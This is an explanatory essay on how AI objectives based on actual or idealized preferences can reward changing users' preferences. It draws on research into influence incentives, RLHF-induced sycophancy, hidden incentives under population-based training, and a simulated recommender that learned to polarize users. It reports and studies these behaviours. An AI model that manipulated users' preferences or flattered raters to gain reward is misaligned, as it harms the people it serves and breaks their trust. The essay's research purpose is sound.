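# How AI can manipulate both people's actual preferences and models of their idealized values

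## Serving what people want now or what they would want on reflection

People who build an AI system to help its users have to decide what counts as helping. Most systems in use rely on preferences that people already show. A recommender system ranks posts by how likely a user is to click them, and a company trains its chatbot to give answers that people rate highly. Philosophers and some AI researchers have proposed relying instead on what a person would want with more information and more time to think. Both standards depend on the person's own wishes, so a capable system can score well by changing those wishes, or by distorting the estimate of what they would be on reflection, and then satisfying the altered version.

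Ana, a hypothetical user, reads the news through an AI assistant that records which headlines she opens. She mostly opens the ones that make her angry, though she says she would rather be well informed. An assistant with an actual-preference target, an objective that depends on what people currently choose, say or rate highly, might follow her clicks and show her more stories that anger her. It might also follow her stated wish to be well informed, which is also a present preference. An idealized-value target is an objective that depends on what Ana would want under better conditions, such as having more information and time to reflect. That could match what she says now, but on reflection she might instead decide to read less news altogether, or conclude that some stories deserve her anger.

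### Clicks, ratings and stated wishes

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from choices, from stated preferences, which they learn by asking people. Commercial recommender systems rely heavily on revealed preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that designers have widely dropped systems that use people's ratings of content, because ratings predict behaviour less well. Stated preferences can also be inaccurate, because people misreport what they want and their answers change with the wording of the question.

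Chatbot developers do use ratings, but these can also differ from what people say they want. Kazeev and Phan (2026) point out in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that people say they want accurate and honest AI, but tend to favour answers that agree with them when they judge particular responses. Training on such judgements produces sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Because Ana's clicks, ratings and stated wishes can differ, a designer who sets out to serve "what Ana wants now" has already chosen among them.

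The designer then has to turn the chosen signal into numbers. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual method, a model of choice called Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the value she expects from it, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. Suppose β is 1 and Ana, offered an angry headline and a sober report, opens the angry one 80% of the time. Those are odds of four to one, so under the model the angry headline's expected value is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4 units.

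The formula doesn't distinguish what Ana values from what she finds hard to resist. If β may be negative, the same clicks are also consistent with Ana disliking outrage by 1.4 units and systematically acting against her own preferences. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that, in general, observation can't determine both what a person prefers and how rational she is without an added assumption about what counts as rational. Targeting actual preferences therefore also requires interpretation, but it starts from a record that anyone with access to the logs can check.

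A reward function scores what happens as the system runs, such as one point whenever Ana opens an article. A policy is the system's rule for what to do in each situation, here which headlines to show Ana given what it has recorded about her. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. The optimization horizon is how far into the future training counts that reward.

A recommender's best policy depends on how far ahead it optimizes. If only the next click counts, the best choice is whatever Ana is most likely to open now. Over a year, the recommender may get more clicks by showing her something today that she only half likes, if that makes her a heavier reader by spring. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that no recommender can addict a user in a single step, but a capable one that optimizes over many steps could try. A short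 horizon doesn't guarantee good behaviour, though, because clickbait gets clicks immediately. Some platforms considered longer horizons partly to get rid of it.

### What a person would want with better information

The idea of looking past people's present desires is much older than AI. A person may want to drink from a glass because they believe it holds water, when it actually holds bleach. A LessWrong essay co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88 traces the standard way of handling such cases to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. Simple versions of this idea fail when a person benefits from seeking information. Someone going to the cinema should look up the session times, but her fully informed self already knows them and has no desire to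 look.

Peter Railton's paper "Moral Realism" (1986) avoids this problem by making the informed self an adviser. Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of A's own psychology, circumstances and history, and calls the result A+. In the passage reproduced in the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), A's good depends on what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want", rather than on what A+ wants for himself. In Railton's own example, as Zhuang (2025) retells it in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Lonnie feels unwell and wants milk. An idealized Lonnie knows that clear liquids would help and would want the actual Lonnie to want those. Likewise, Ana's good depends on what an idealized Ana would want the real Ana to read in the twenty minutes she has at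 breakfast, even though the idealized Ana would have no use for a news assistant herself.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, turned a similar idea into a proposed goal for a very powerful AI. In the opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, since Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to humanity. It is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. The AI would act on these extrapolated wishes where they agree, and people's own wishes would also govern how the extrapolation is done. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point, a way to ask humanity what kind of AI it would want, and allowed that the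 answer might not be CEV.

A reflection procedure is the set of steps that lead from a person's present views to her idealized values, whether she carries them out herself or a computer simulates them. Yudkowsky calls the simulated kind a "dynamic", and his essay proposes several measures of how well one is going. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, and muddle is how inconsistent it is. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Fred would accept the correction about the boxes as soon as he heard it, so its distance is short. A long-distance result would be incomprehensible to the present person.

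CEV belongs to a family of proposals that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes the approach as specifying an AI's values indirectly, by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Yudkowsky explained the motive in a comment on the LessWrong essay, saying that human values are many and a programmer who lists them by hand may leave one out. The essay also distinguishes CEV from theories like Railton's. Railton was trying to say what a person's good consists in, so his account has to give a plausible answer in every case. CEV is a method for finding out what is good for people, so an approximately right answer might be enough.

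### The case for idealizing and the case against

The main reason to serve what people would want on reflection is that what they want now can be mistaken. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy. He doesn't know that the puppy is a robot with no consciousness, and if he did, he would stop caring about it in this way. It would be odd to say that working hard to make the robot happy serves Alfred well.

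A system can also help create the wants it serves. Franklin and colleagues stress that preferences and behaviour shape each other, so a year of angry headlines may have helped to create the taste that Ana's assistant now measures. Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that when a recommender starts to do better, it is hard to tell whether it has come to understand its users, the users have changed, or it has trained them into habits that raise its score. A high click rate is then poor evidence of good service. An idealized standard at least lets us ask whether Ana would stand by her taste for outrage if she knew how she acquired it.

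The main objection to serving what people would want on reflection is that nobody can observe it. Yudkowsky concedes that people have no display on the back of the neck that shows their volition, and warns that calling a program a volition-extrapolating dynamic does not make it one. Someone could give the same name to a process that imagines Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. Zhuang presses a related point against Railton. David is miserable in a foreign city and does not know that there is a music festival near his apartment. If music is good for David in itself, rather than as a means to something else, outsiders with all the descriptive facts may still be unable to tell whether an idealized David would want him to go. Zhuang thinks Railton's account then risks circularity, because it rests on what David himself finds good.

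It is also hard to say which conditions for reflection are better. Philosophers usually ask for full information, calm and plenty of time. Franklin and colleagues reply that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences, meaning preferences about which preferences to have or how they may change. Some people feel that the emotional parts of life reveal their true wishes, and a procedure that removes emotion would misrepresent these people. The result may also depend on the order in which a person encounters the arguments.

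Yudkowsky also worried about abuse. His essay advises people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. This suggests that the strength of the objection from unobservability depends roughly on how far one extrapolates. In the bleach case, one can tell the person what is in the glass and see what she does. The objection is strongest when the extrapolation goes far beyond a person's current wishes, because the person cannot confirm the result and has to trust whoever produced it. Kazeev and Phan agree that revealed preferences make a bad target, but partly for this reason they decline to rely on extrapolation. They would first train AI for competence, within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, because outsiders can test for these today.

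### Influence and manipulation

Influence here means any change in a person's preferences or values relative to a baseline, which is how they would have developed without the system. Ana's tastes of a year ago make a poor baseline, because people change anyway. Influence is not always bad. As Carroll and colleagues note, a mathematics tutor that changed nothing in its pupils' minds would be useless. A news service that corrects a false belief is also doing its job.

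An objective has an influence incentive when every best policy for it changes people's preferences, whether or not anyone intended this. Carroll and colleagues use a looser test from causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that trace how a system's actions lead to its reward. Under that test, an incentive exists if some path from action to reward runs through the person. Ana's assistant meets it because today's headlines affect her mood and tastes, which affect tomorrow's clicks, and the clicks are the reward. Finding out whether the best policy uses that path takes a formal model of changing preferences. Even if the best policy does use it, a system with little data or weak training may never find that policy.

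Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, though writers on the subject disagree about whether it must also be hidden or intended. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum require both, defining manipulation as intentionally and covertly exploiting weaknesses in someone's decision-making. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative chatbots, also requires concealment. It defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. Ashton and Franklin instead agree with the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, who hold that a person can be manipulated while knowing that it is happening, and even how it works.

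Carroll and colleagues lean towards treating concealment as necessary for manipulation. They argue that when people know about an influence, it is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. Matija Franklin, Philip Tomei and Rebecca Gorman raise guilt trips as a counterexample in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), and it seems a good one. The target of a guilt trip often sees what is going on and gives in anyway. This is hard to call coercion, at least on the definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, where the coercer leaves the victim only one acceptable option. Concealment seems to be common in manipulation but not required for it. Even if Ana's assistant told her that it ranks stories by how angry they make her, the ranking could still exploit her temper.

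Intent is harder, because it is unclear what it means for software. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Without an intent requirement, a system that finds a harmful trick through random trial and error counts as a manipulator. But requiring intent means an investigator has to establish what the system foresaw, and many systems, including language models, have no explicit model of the world to read. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that lawyers could impute intent from the aims of the designers, the product or the user, or ask only whether the harm was foreseeable, as negligence law does. Foreseeability suits Ana's case best, since perhaps nobody at the company wanted her to be angry.

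These disputes affect what an investigator would have to prove. Under the broad definition, it is enough to show that the system changed what Ana wants, or what she would conclude on reflection, by bypassing her judgement. An assistant that serves her present wants can do this by cultivating the ones that are easy to satisfy, and one that serves her idealized values can do it by choosing what she reads while she reflects or by skewing the model that reflects on her behalf. Old logs may show that her tastes have shifted, but tastes shift for many reasons. If the model of her reflection is skewed, there is no record of what she would actually conclude to compare it with, though someone may be able to inspect the steps it took. It is therefore unclear which kind of corruption leaves more evidence.

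## Why rewarding satisfied preferences can reward changing them

A news assistant rewarded for clicks earns the same reward for an extra click whether it got better at finding stories Ana already likes or changed her into someone who clicks more. Most methods for training AI on people's preferences assume that those preferences stay fixed, so they don't specify which of Ana's judgments should count if she feels differently about the same headline in March and September.

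*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified and called it manipulation.

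### A model of changing preferences

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the world can be in, the actions a system can take, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and one reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them. They call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

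- S, the states of the world, such as which stories are available today.
- Θ, the cognitive states that the person can be in. Each one, θ, has its own reward function.
- A, the actions, such as which headline to show.
- T, the transition rule, which gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action.
- R_θ, the family of reward functions, one for each θ.

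Ana's cognitive state is everything about her that affects how she evaluates the assistant's actions, including her beliefs and emotions. The definition is this broad because current methods for learning what people want cannot reliably separate preferences from moods or mistakes. Correcting one of Ana's false beliefs may therefore count as changing her reward function, just as making her angrier does.

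In this model, a policy influences Ana if it changes the probabilities of the paths her cognitive state could take, compared with a policy of doing nothing. An objective can have an influence incentive even when the influence is only a side effect. For example, if an objective rewards only random behaviour, and random headlines happen to shift Ana's tastes, it has an influence incentive even though her tastes play no part in the reward.

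A DR-MDP doesn't determine a best policy until someone chooses which reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose. A designer could treat Ana's state of mind as part of the world and use a single reward function that depends on it, but would still have to decide whether to score Tuesday's headline by what Ana thinks on Tuesday, what she thought on Monday or what she will think next year.

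### Bob and the conspiracy content

The most familiar choice is real-time reward, which scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment:

Real-time reward = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

Here sₜ, aₜ and θₜ are the state, the action and the cognitive state at step t, and H is the optimization horizon. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time approximately optimizes this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants when she makes it.

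Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Bob, who naturally dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can either show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores the system doing nothing at +10 and showing him the content at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores showing the content at +100 and doing nothing at −100.

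Over H steps, leaving Bob alone earns 10H. Showing him the content at every step earns −100 on the first step, while he still objects, and +100 on each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. Leaving him alone earns more over one step (10 against −100) or two (20 against 0). Over three steps, showing him the content earns more (100 against 30), and each further step widens the gap by 90. Delaying his conversion lowers the total, since each step of waiting earns 10 instead of the 100 it would earn if he were already converted. Every optimal policy with a horizon of three or more steps therefore converts him, even though nobody set out to promote conspiracy theories.

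One could object that if conversion is so bad for Bob, his −100 is too small and should grow with the number of steps he would spend as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that this would let the natural Bob vote strategically. The converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and each would keep exaggerating to outweigh the other. This reply seems right, but the example still depends on its numbers. If the converted Bob scored everything at −100, converting him would never be optimal.

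Real-time reward also assumes that scores from different states of mind share a scale. In another of the paper's examples, a person initially scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20. In both states, she prefers to be left alone, and leaving her alone for three steps would earn 15. But influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The policy that maximizes reward influences her even though she always prefers to be left alone, because her scores are higher in the influenced state. If Ana rates everything more highly when she is agitated, an assistant that maximizes her ratings can get higher ratings by agitating her.

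The same arithmetic can describe influence that many people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues apply Bob's payoffs to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to keep nudging her, even when she is tired. A formula that uses only states, actions and scores can't treat Bob and Diana differently, so an influence incentive is not proof of manipulation.

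### When influence pays in the long run

Bob's payoffs were chosen to make a point, so it matters how often real cases would resemble his. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result, Theorem 1, for a simple class of DR-MDPs with finitely many states, only two cognitive states, and deterministic transitions. The person starts in her original cognitive state and can leave it only if the system takes a particular influencing action in a state that the system can reach. Once she leaves, she can never return.

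The theorem compares the long-run average reward per step that some policy can earn after influencing her with the highest such average available to any policy that never influences her. If the first average is higher by some positive margin and the horizon is long enough, every best policy for real-time reward influences her.

This happens because the system loses a fixed amount of reward in bringing about the change, while its gain keeps growing. Suppose it loses 1,000 points changing Ana's preferences and then earns two more points per step. It breaks even after 500 further steps, and beyond that influence is the better policy. The proof relies on the same fact, since a fixed loss spread over more steps shrinks towards zero per step.

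The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because doing nothing brings him back to his natural state, but his long-run averages of 100 and 10 lead to the same result. For Ana's assistant, the main condition is that some lasting change would make her click more on average, and it would be surprising if none did. But the theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be.

### Scoring by the end, by the start or one step at a time

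A designer could try to remove the incentive by scoring Bob's experience differently. Final reward uses the preferences he has at the end, and initial reward uses those he had at the start. Myopic reward uses his current preferences but counts only the next step. The table compares them over three steps, with Bob starting in his natural state.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy content |
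|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at that step | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Myopic reward | Bob's at that step, ignoring later steps | 10 at each step | −100 at the first step |

Final reward has some appeal because people often judge things better in hindsight, but it ignores Bob's original objection. It rewards influence even with a horizon of one, because the converted Bob scores his own conversion at +100, while an unconverted Bob would score inaction at only +10.

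Standard training on human feedback resembles this objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a chatbot's answers, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce the kind they prefer. A rater judges an answer after reading it, so her judgment reflects any change of mind it caused. The chatbot can be rewarded for flattering her, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues suggest that sycophancy and some deceptive behaviour may arise this way.

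The comparison depends on treating each token, or fragment of text, as a step that could influence the rater, and on assuming that she starts every answer in the same frame of mind. If a whole answer is one step, the same training looks more like myopic reward. Developers also pool feedback from many people in many moods, so the learned reward function may not match anyone's preferences at any particular time. Carroll and colleagues expect such an unplanned mixture to create influence incentives too, unless it happens to balance the conflicting preferences correctly.

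Initial reward seems safer because changing Bob's preferences doesn't change the standard used to score the system. This protects him if the developer learned his preferences before he became a conspiracy theorist. If the developer learned them afterwards, the highest-scoring policy keeps showing him conspiracy content, and converts him again if he returns to his natural state. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again later may not help, because he may just repeat the preference that the system has kept in place. A therapy chatbot trained on what a client endorses at the first session could likewise reinforce unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question.

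A cooking game shows how initial reward differs from real-time reward. A person and a robot make soup together, and the person comes to enjoy whichever job they do more of, putting onions into pots or delivering finished soups. Each soup takes three onions but only one delivery, so someone who enjoys handling onions can collect more reward. Suppose the player starts out enjoying only deliveries. A robot with real-time reward can gain by blocking the plates until the player starts handling onions and learns to like it. A robot with initial reward can instead gain by keeping the player away from onions, so that their preference doesn't change.

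Maximizing initial reward can even mean changing the preferences that define it. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. The best policy by his initial reward makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He then drinks two, which satisfies his original wish, but by his new standard his score has fallen from −1 to −5. Any objective built on one privileged reward function can have this problem, including one based on an estimate of someone's idealized values.

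### Why no choice of horizon removes every incentive

If a system influences people because changing them will earn it more reward later, the obvious remedy is to have it maximize only immediate reward. Such a myopic system, with a horizon of one, has no reason to accept a loss now for a gain later. It would leave the natural Bob as he is, but it would keep showing conspiracy content to a Bob who already believed it.

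Clickbait is still rewarded, however. In Carroll and colleagues' example, it also leaves the reader disillusioned with later recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary story scores 5 points and clickbait scores 8, but anything Ana sees the day after clickbait scores only 1. A system that plans only for today shows clickbait. One that plans for today and tomorrow does best by showing an ordinary story today and clickbait tomorrow, because its plan doesn't count the lower score on the day after that. If it makes a new two-day plan every morning, it keeps postponing the clickbait and never shows it.

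Short-sighted optimization can also cause harm gradually. In an example from *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a recommender that optimizes immediate enjoyment shows more and more short, high-stimulation content, which may shorten people's attention spans. This can happen even if the recommender doesn't benefit from shorter attention spans.

A longer horizon can reveal harms like Ana's lost trust, which is partly why YouTube explored one. But it also brings back strategies that take many steps, so it could replace clickbait with addiction.

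The incentive can also appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. The system has to stick with whichever course it starts. Influence first earns more than doing nothing at a horizon of six steps, where the totals are 10 and 6. It still earns more at fifteen steps, by 19 to 15, but at sixteen it earns less, by 15 to 16. A designer who cut the horizon from twenty steps to ten as a precaution would therefore create the incentive.

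It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. Suppose a video site predicts how long a user's whole session will last if she sees a given video next, and always picks the video with the highest prediction. Carroll and colleagues use YouTube, which was optimizing session watch time in 2016, as an example of this problem. The method seems myopic because each choice concerns only the next video. But the length of the session also depends on the videos that follow, and the site keeps retraining its predictor on the sessions its own choices produce. This cycle works like a standard algorithm for long-horizon reinforcement learning. If the predictions become accurate enough, it converges on the policy that maximizes the length of the whole session. Prediction errors, changing users and the filters that sites add for variety may weaken the effect in practice.

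### Learners that only seem short-sighted

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners designed to be short-sighted stay that way. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data that its own behaviour causes. Ana's assistant can cause it by changing what she clicks (concept shift) or who uses the service (covariate shift). If the readers who are hardest to predict leave, the assistant's accuracy rises even though nobody's tastes have changed. Such shifts aren't always bad, since a good collision warning changes its own data by making near-crashes rarer.

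Krueger and colleagues distinguish between having an incentive and acting on it. A learner has an incentive to cause a shift if doing so would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not learn to exploit it, even with unlimited capacity and experience, and revealed if the learner would. Designers often rely on keeping the incentive hidden, for example by rewarding only the current step, but a later change to the training method may reveal it without anyone noticing.

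To check for this, they built two tests simple enough that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. One adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The learner plays against its own previous move and receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | +½ |
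| Defected | −1 | −½ |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that counts only the current reward should defect every time, even though this earns −½ per round in the long run and steady cooperation would earn 0. A learner that cooperates therefore fails the test, because it is giving up reward now to improve the conditions it will face later, much as a recommender might give up a click today to get Ana reading more by spring.

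The other test is a prediction task with two random quantities, each with an average of zero, so the best guess for both is zero. If the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next round and becomes easy to predict. The bad guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes later errors smaller.

Simple learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often failed. The rewards were the same as before, so an auditor who read only the reward function could not have told the learners that passed from those that failed.

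A longer view is only part of the explanation. The learners also began to cooperate when the experimenters instead used an outer learning process that added up rewards over several steps, but not when that process counted only one step. Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it selected learners after every step, based on that step's reward alone. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to have good conditions and survive the selection.

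Even a single learner could fail in a similar way. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, although it gave no weight to future rewards. Because it usually repeated its previous move, it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, and defected after defecting, which earned −½, so defection no longer looked clearly better. The experimenters had to choose the starting conditions specially to get this result, since otherwise the algorithm always learned to defect. The runs show that this kind of failure is possible, but not that it is common.

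The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. If a learner makes a sacrifice in copy 3, it has moved to copy 4 by the time the benefit arrives, so the learner that replaced it in copy 3 gets the benefit. Selection is then less likely to favour the learner that made the sacrifice. Swapping reduced cooperation nearly to the level of simple learners in most settings, and it prevented the Q-learning failures entirely. However, with only ten learners and selection at every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

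Swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news service. In this simulation, readers become more interested in any topic the recommender puts at the top, and they use the service more if they like what they find there. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. When equally accurate recommenders were compared, population-based training was associated with more drift than ordinary training only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

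Krueger and colleagues built drift into the simulation, so it can't show that real news services change their readers in this way. It does show that changing the training method can increase the drift even if the measure of success stays the same. Hiding incentives by swapping can stop a recommender from benefiting later from changing a particular reader, but it doesn't stop all drift, because every top story in this simulation still makes that reader more interested in its topic.

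## Evidence from recommender systems and chatbots trained on user approval

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a system changes people's preferences, that its objective rewards the change, and that the system has learned to exploit this. Suppose Ana's taste for angry headlines grows during a year with her news assistant. The assistant may have caused this, or an election may have. Even if the assistant caused it, the new taste may not have led to extra clicks. And even if it did, the assistant may have produced the taste by accident while learning which stories she already liked.

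Each claim needs different evidence. Random assignment can show that a system changes preferences, because the people assigned not to use it provide a baseline. To show that the objective rewards the change, researchers have to find that people with altered preferences give more clicks or better ratings than they otherwise would have. An incentive to influence people doesn't establish this on its own, because it can come from a side effect. To show that a system has learned to exploit the change, researchers have to examine its policy.

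*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering as a recommender manipulating people's opinions to get more engagement later, and gives an exact test for whether a recommender exploits it. Tampering is "learnable" if the recommender can affect a user's hidden interests and would gain expected reward by doing so. A recommender exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Nobody can train a real news service under that condition, but a simulation can approximate it.

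### A simulated recommender that polarizes its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a service that makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user. Each comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the service earns a point for every click. The five simulated users are a strong left-winger, a moderate left-winger, a centrist, a moderate right-winger and a strong right-winger. The strong left-winger starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking a post of either other kind. The recommender has no access to these probabilities, only to counts of how many posts of each kind it has shown and how many of them the user clicked.

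The simulation includes one way to change users. When a left-wing or right-wing user sees a post from the opposing side, she becomes more likely to click posts from her own side, up to a 75% chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarized.

The strong left user would click a left-wing post 40% of the time but this right-wing post only 10% of the time, so showing her the right-wing post loses 0.3 expected clicks. If she will see 20 left-wing posts afterward, showing the right-wing post increases total expected clicks as long as it raises her chance of clicking each of them by more than 1.5 percentage points.

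Q-learning found this strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans used its simplest version because, unlike the deep-learning versions common in industry, it provably converges on the best policy. With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, which let it identify the users' politics. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked them. It then switched to left-wing posts for the second half, when the users were more likely to click them than at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist, whom the recommender had no way to polarize, mostly got posts that matched his initial tastes. The same phases appeared with users who were not in the training data.

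The right-wing posts are hard to explain as exploration, because they came after the recommender had inferred which side the user was on. The simulation therefore supports two of the claims, that an engagement objective can reward changing people and that a standard algorithm can learn to exploit this. It can't show that real recommenders change people, because Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed that effect into the simulation.

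Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the recommender with a crude alternative that picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then keeps recommending whichever source has done best. The alternative earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training kept converging on the polarizing policy even though a less manipulative one did about as well. But the alternative's random phase includes about three opposing posts on average, so it polarizes users a little too. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much reward a recommender would lose by not polarizing anyone.

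### Whether real feeds change attitudes

Outside researchers usually can't inspect a platform's policy, but they can change what people see and measure the effects. Recent field experiments have mostly measured political opinions, which are only part of what Ana's assistant could change.

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos and recommendations. They ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. In three of them, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each time from a set of four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for the others, two did. Sessions lasted 23 minutes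 on average. Participants answered questions about their views a week before the session and immediately after it.

The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. Someone choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points because the mix of videos on offer had changed.

Participants' opinions, which Liu and colleagues scored from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), hardly changed. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, but nearly all the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. Both exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives to the right by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that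 recommendations become steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so, again with no substantial effect on their views.

This is good evidence against the idea that a short session of one-sided recommendations radicalizes most viewers. We can infer much less from it about a system that can influence people for a year. Liu and colleagues also stress that they can't rule out effects on small, susceptible groups. If recommendations moved 2% of viewers by 0.5, half the length of the scale, the average would change by only 0.01, which is too small for these experiments to detect.

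A somewhat longer experiment did find an effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) re-ranked people's feeds on X during the 2024 US election campaign. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds, and a language model picked out political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence.

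After three days of normal use, the extension changed some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it moved the hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91% compared with a control group. In the other, it added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants then rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Northeastern University reports that the averages in the published version were about two points in each direction. Piccardi and colleagues compare this change to roughly three years of rising polarization in the United States.

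The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling, so the true effects could be close to zero or about twice the estimates. Participants also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling through feeds with extra hostile posts, but their emotions did not differ significantly in the follow-up survey. About three quarters of them had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

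This is direct evidence that feeds can change people, but it provides little evidence that an engagement objective rewards changing them. Neither experiment significantly changed how often people visited X, how long they spent there, or the rates at which they liked and reshared posts. The estimates are noisy, though. Participants who saw more hostility reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and even that difference was not statistically significant. Because the researchers chose the ranking, the results also can't show what X's own algorithm has learned to do.

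### What happens when people switch X's algorithm on

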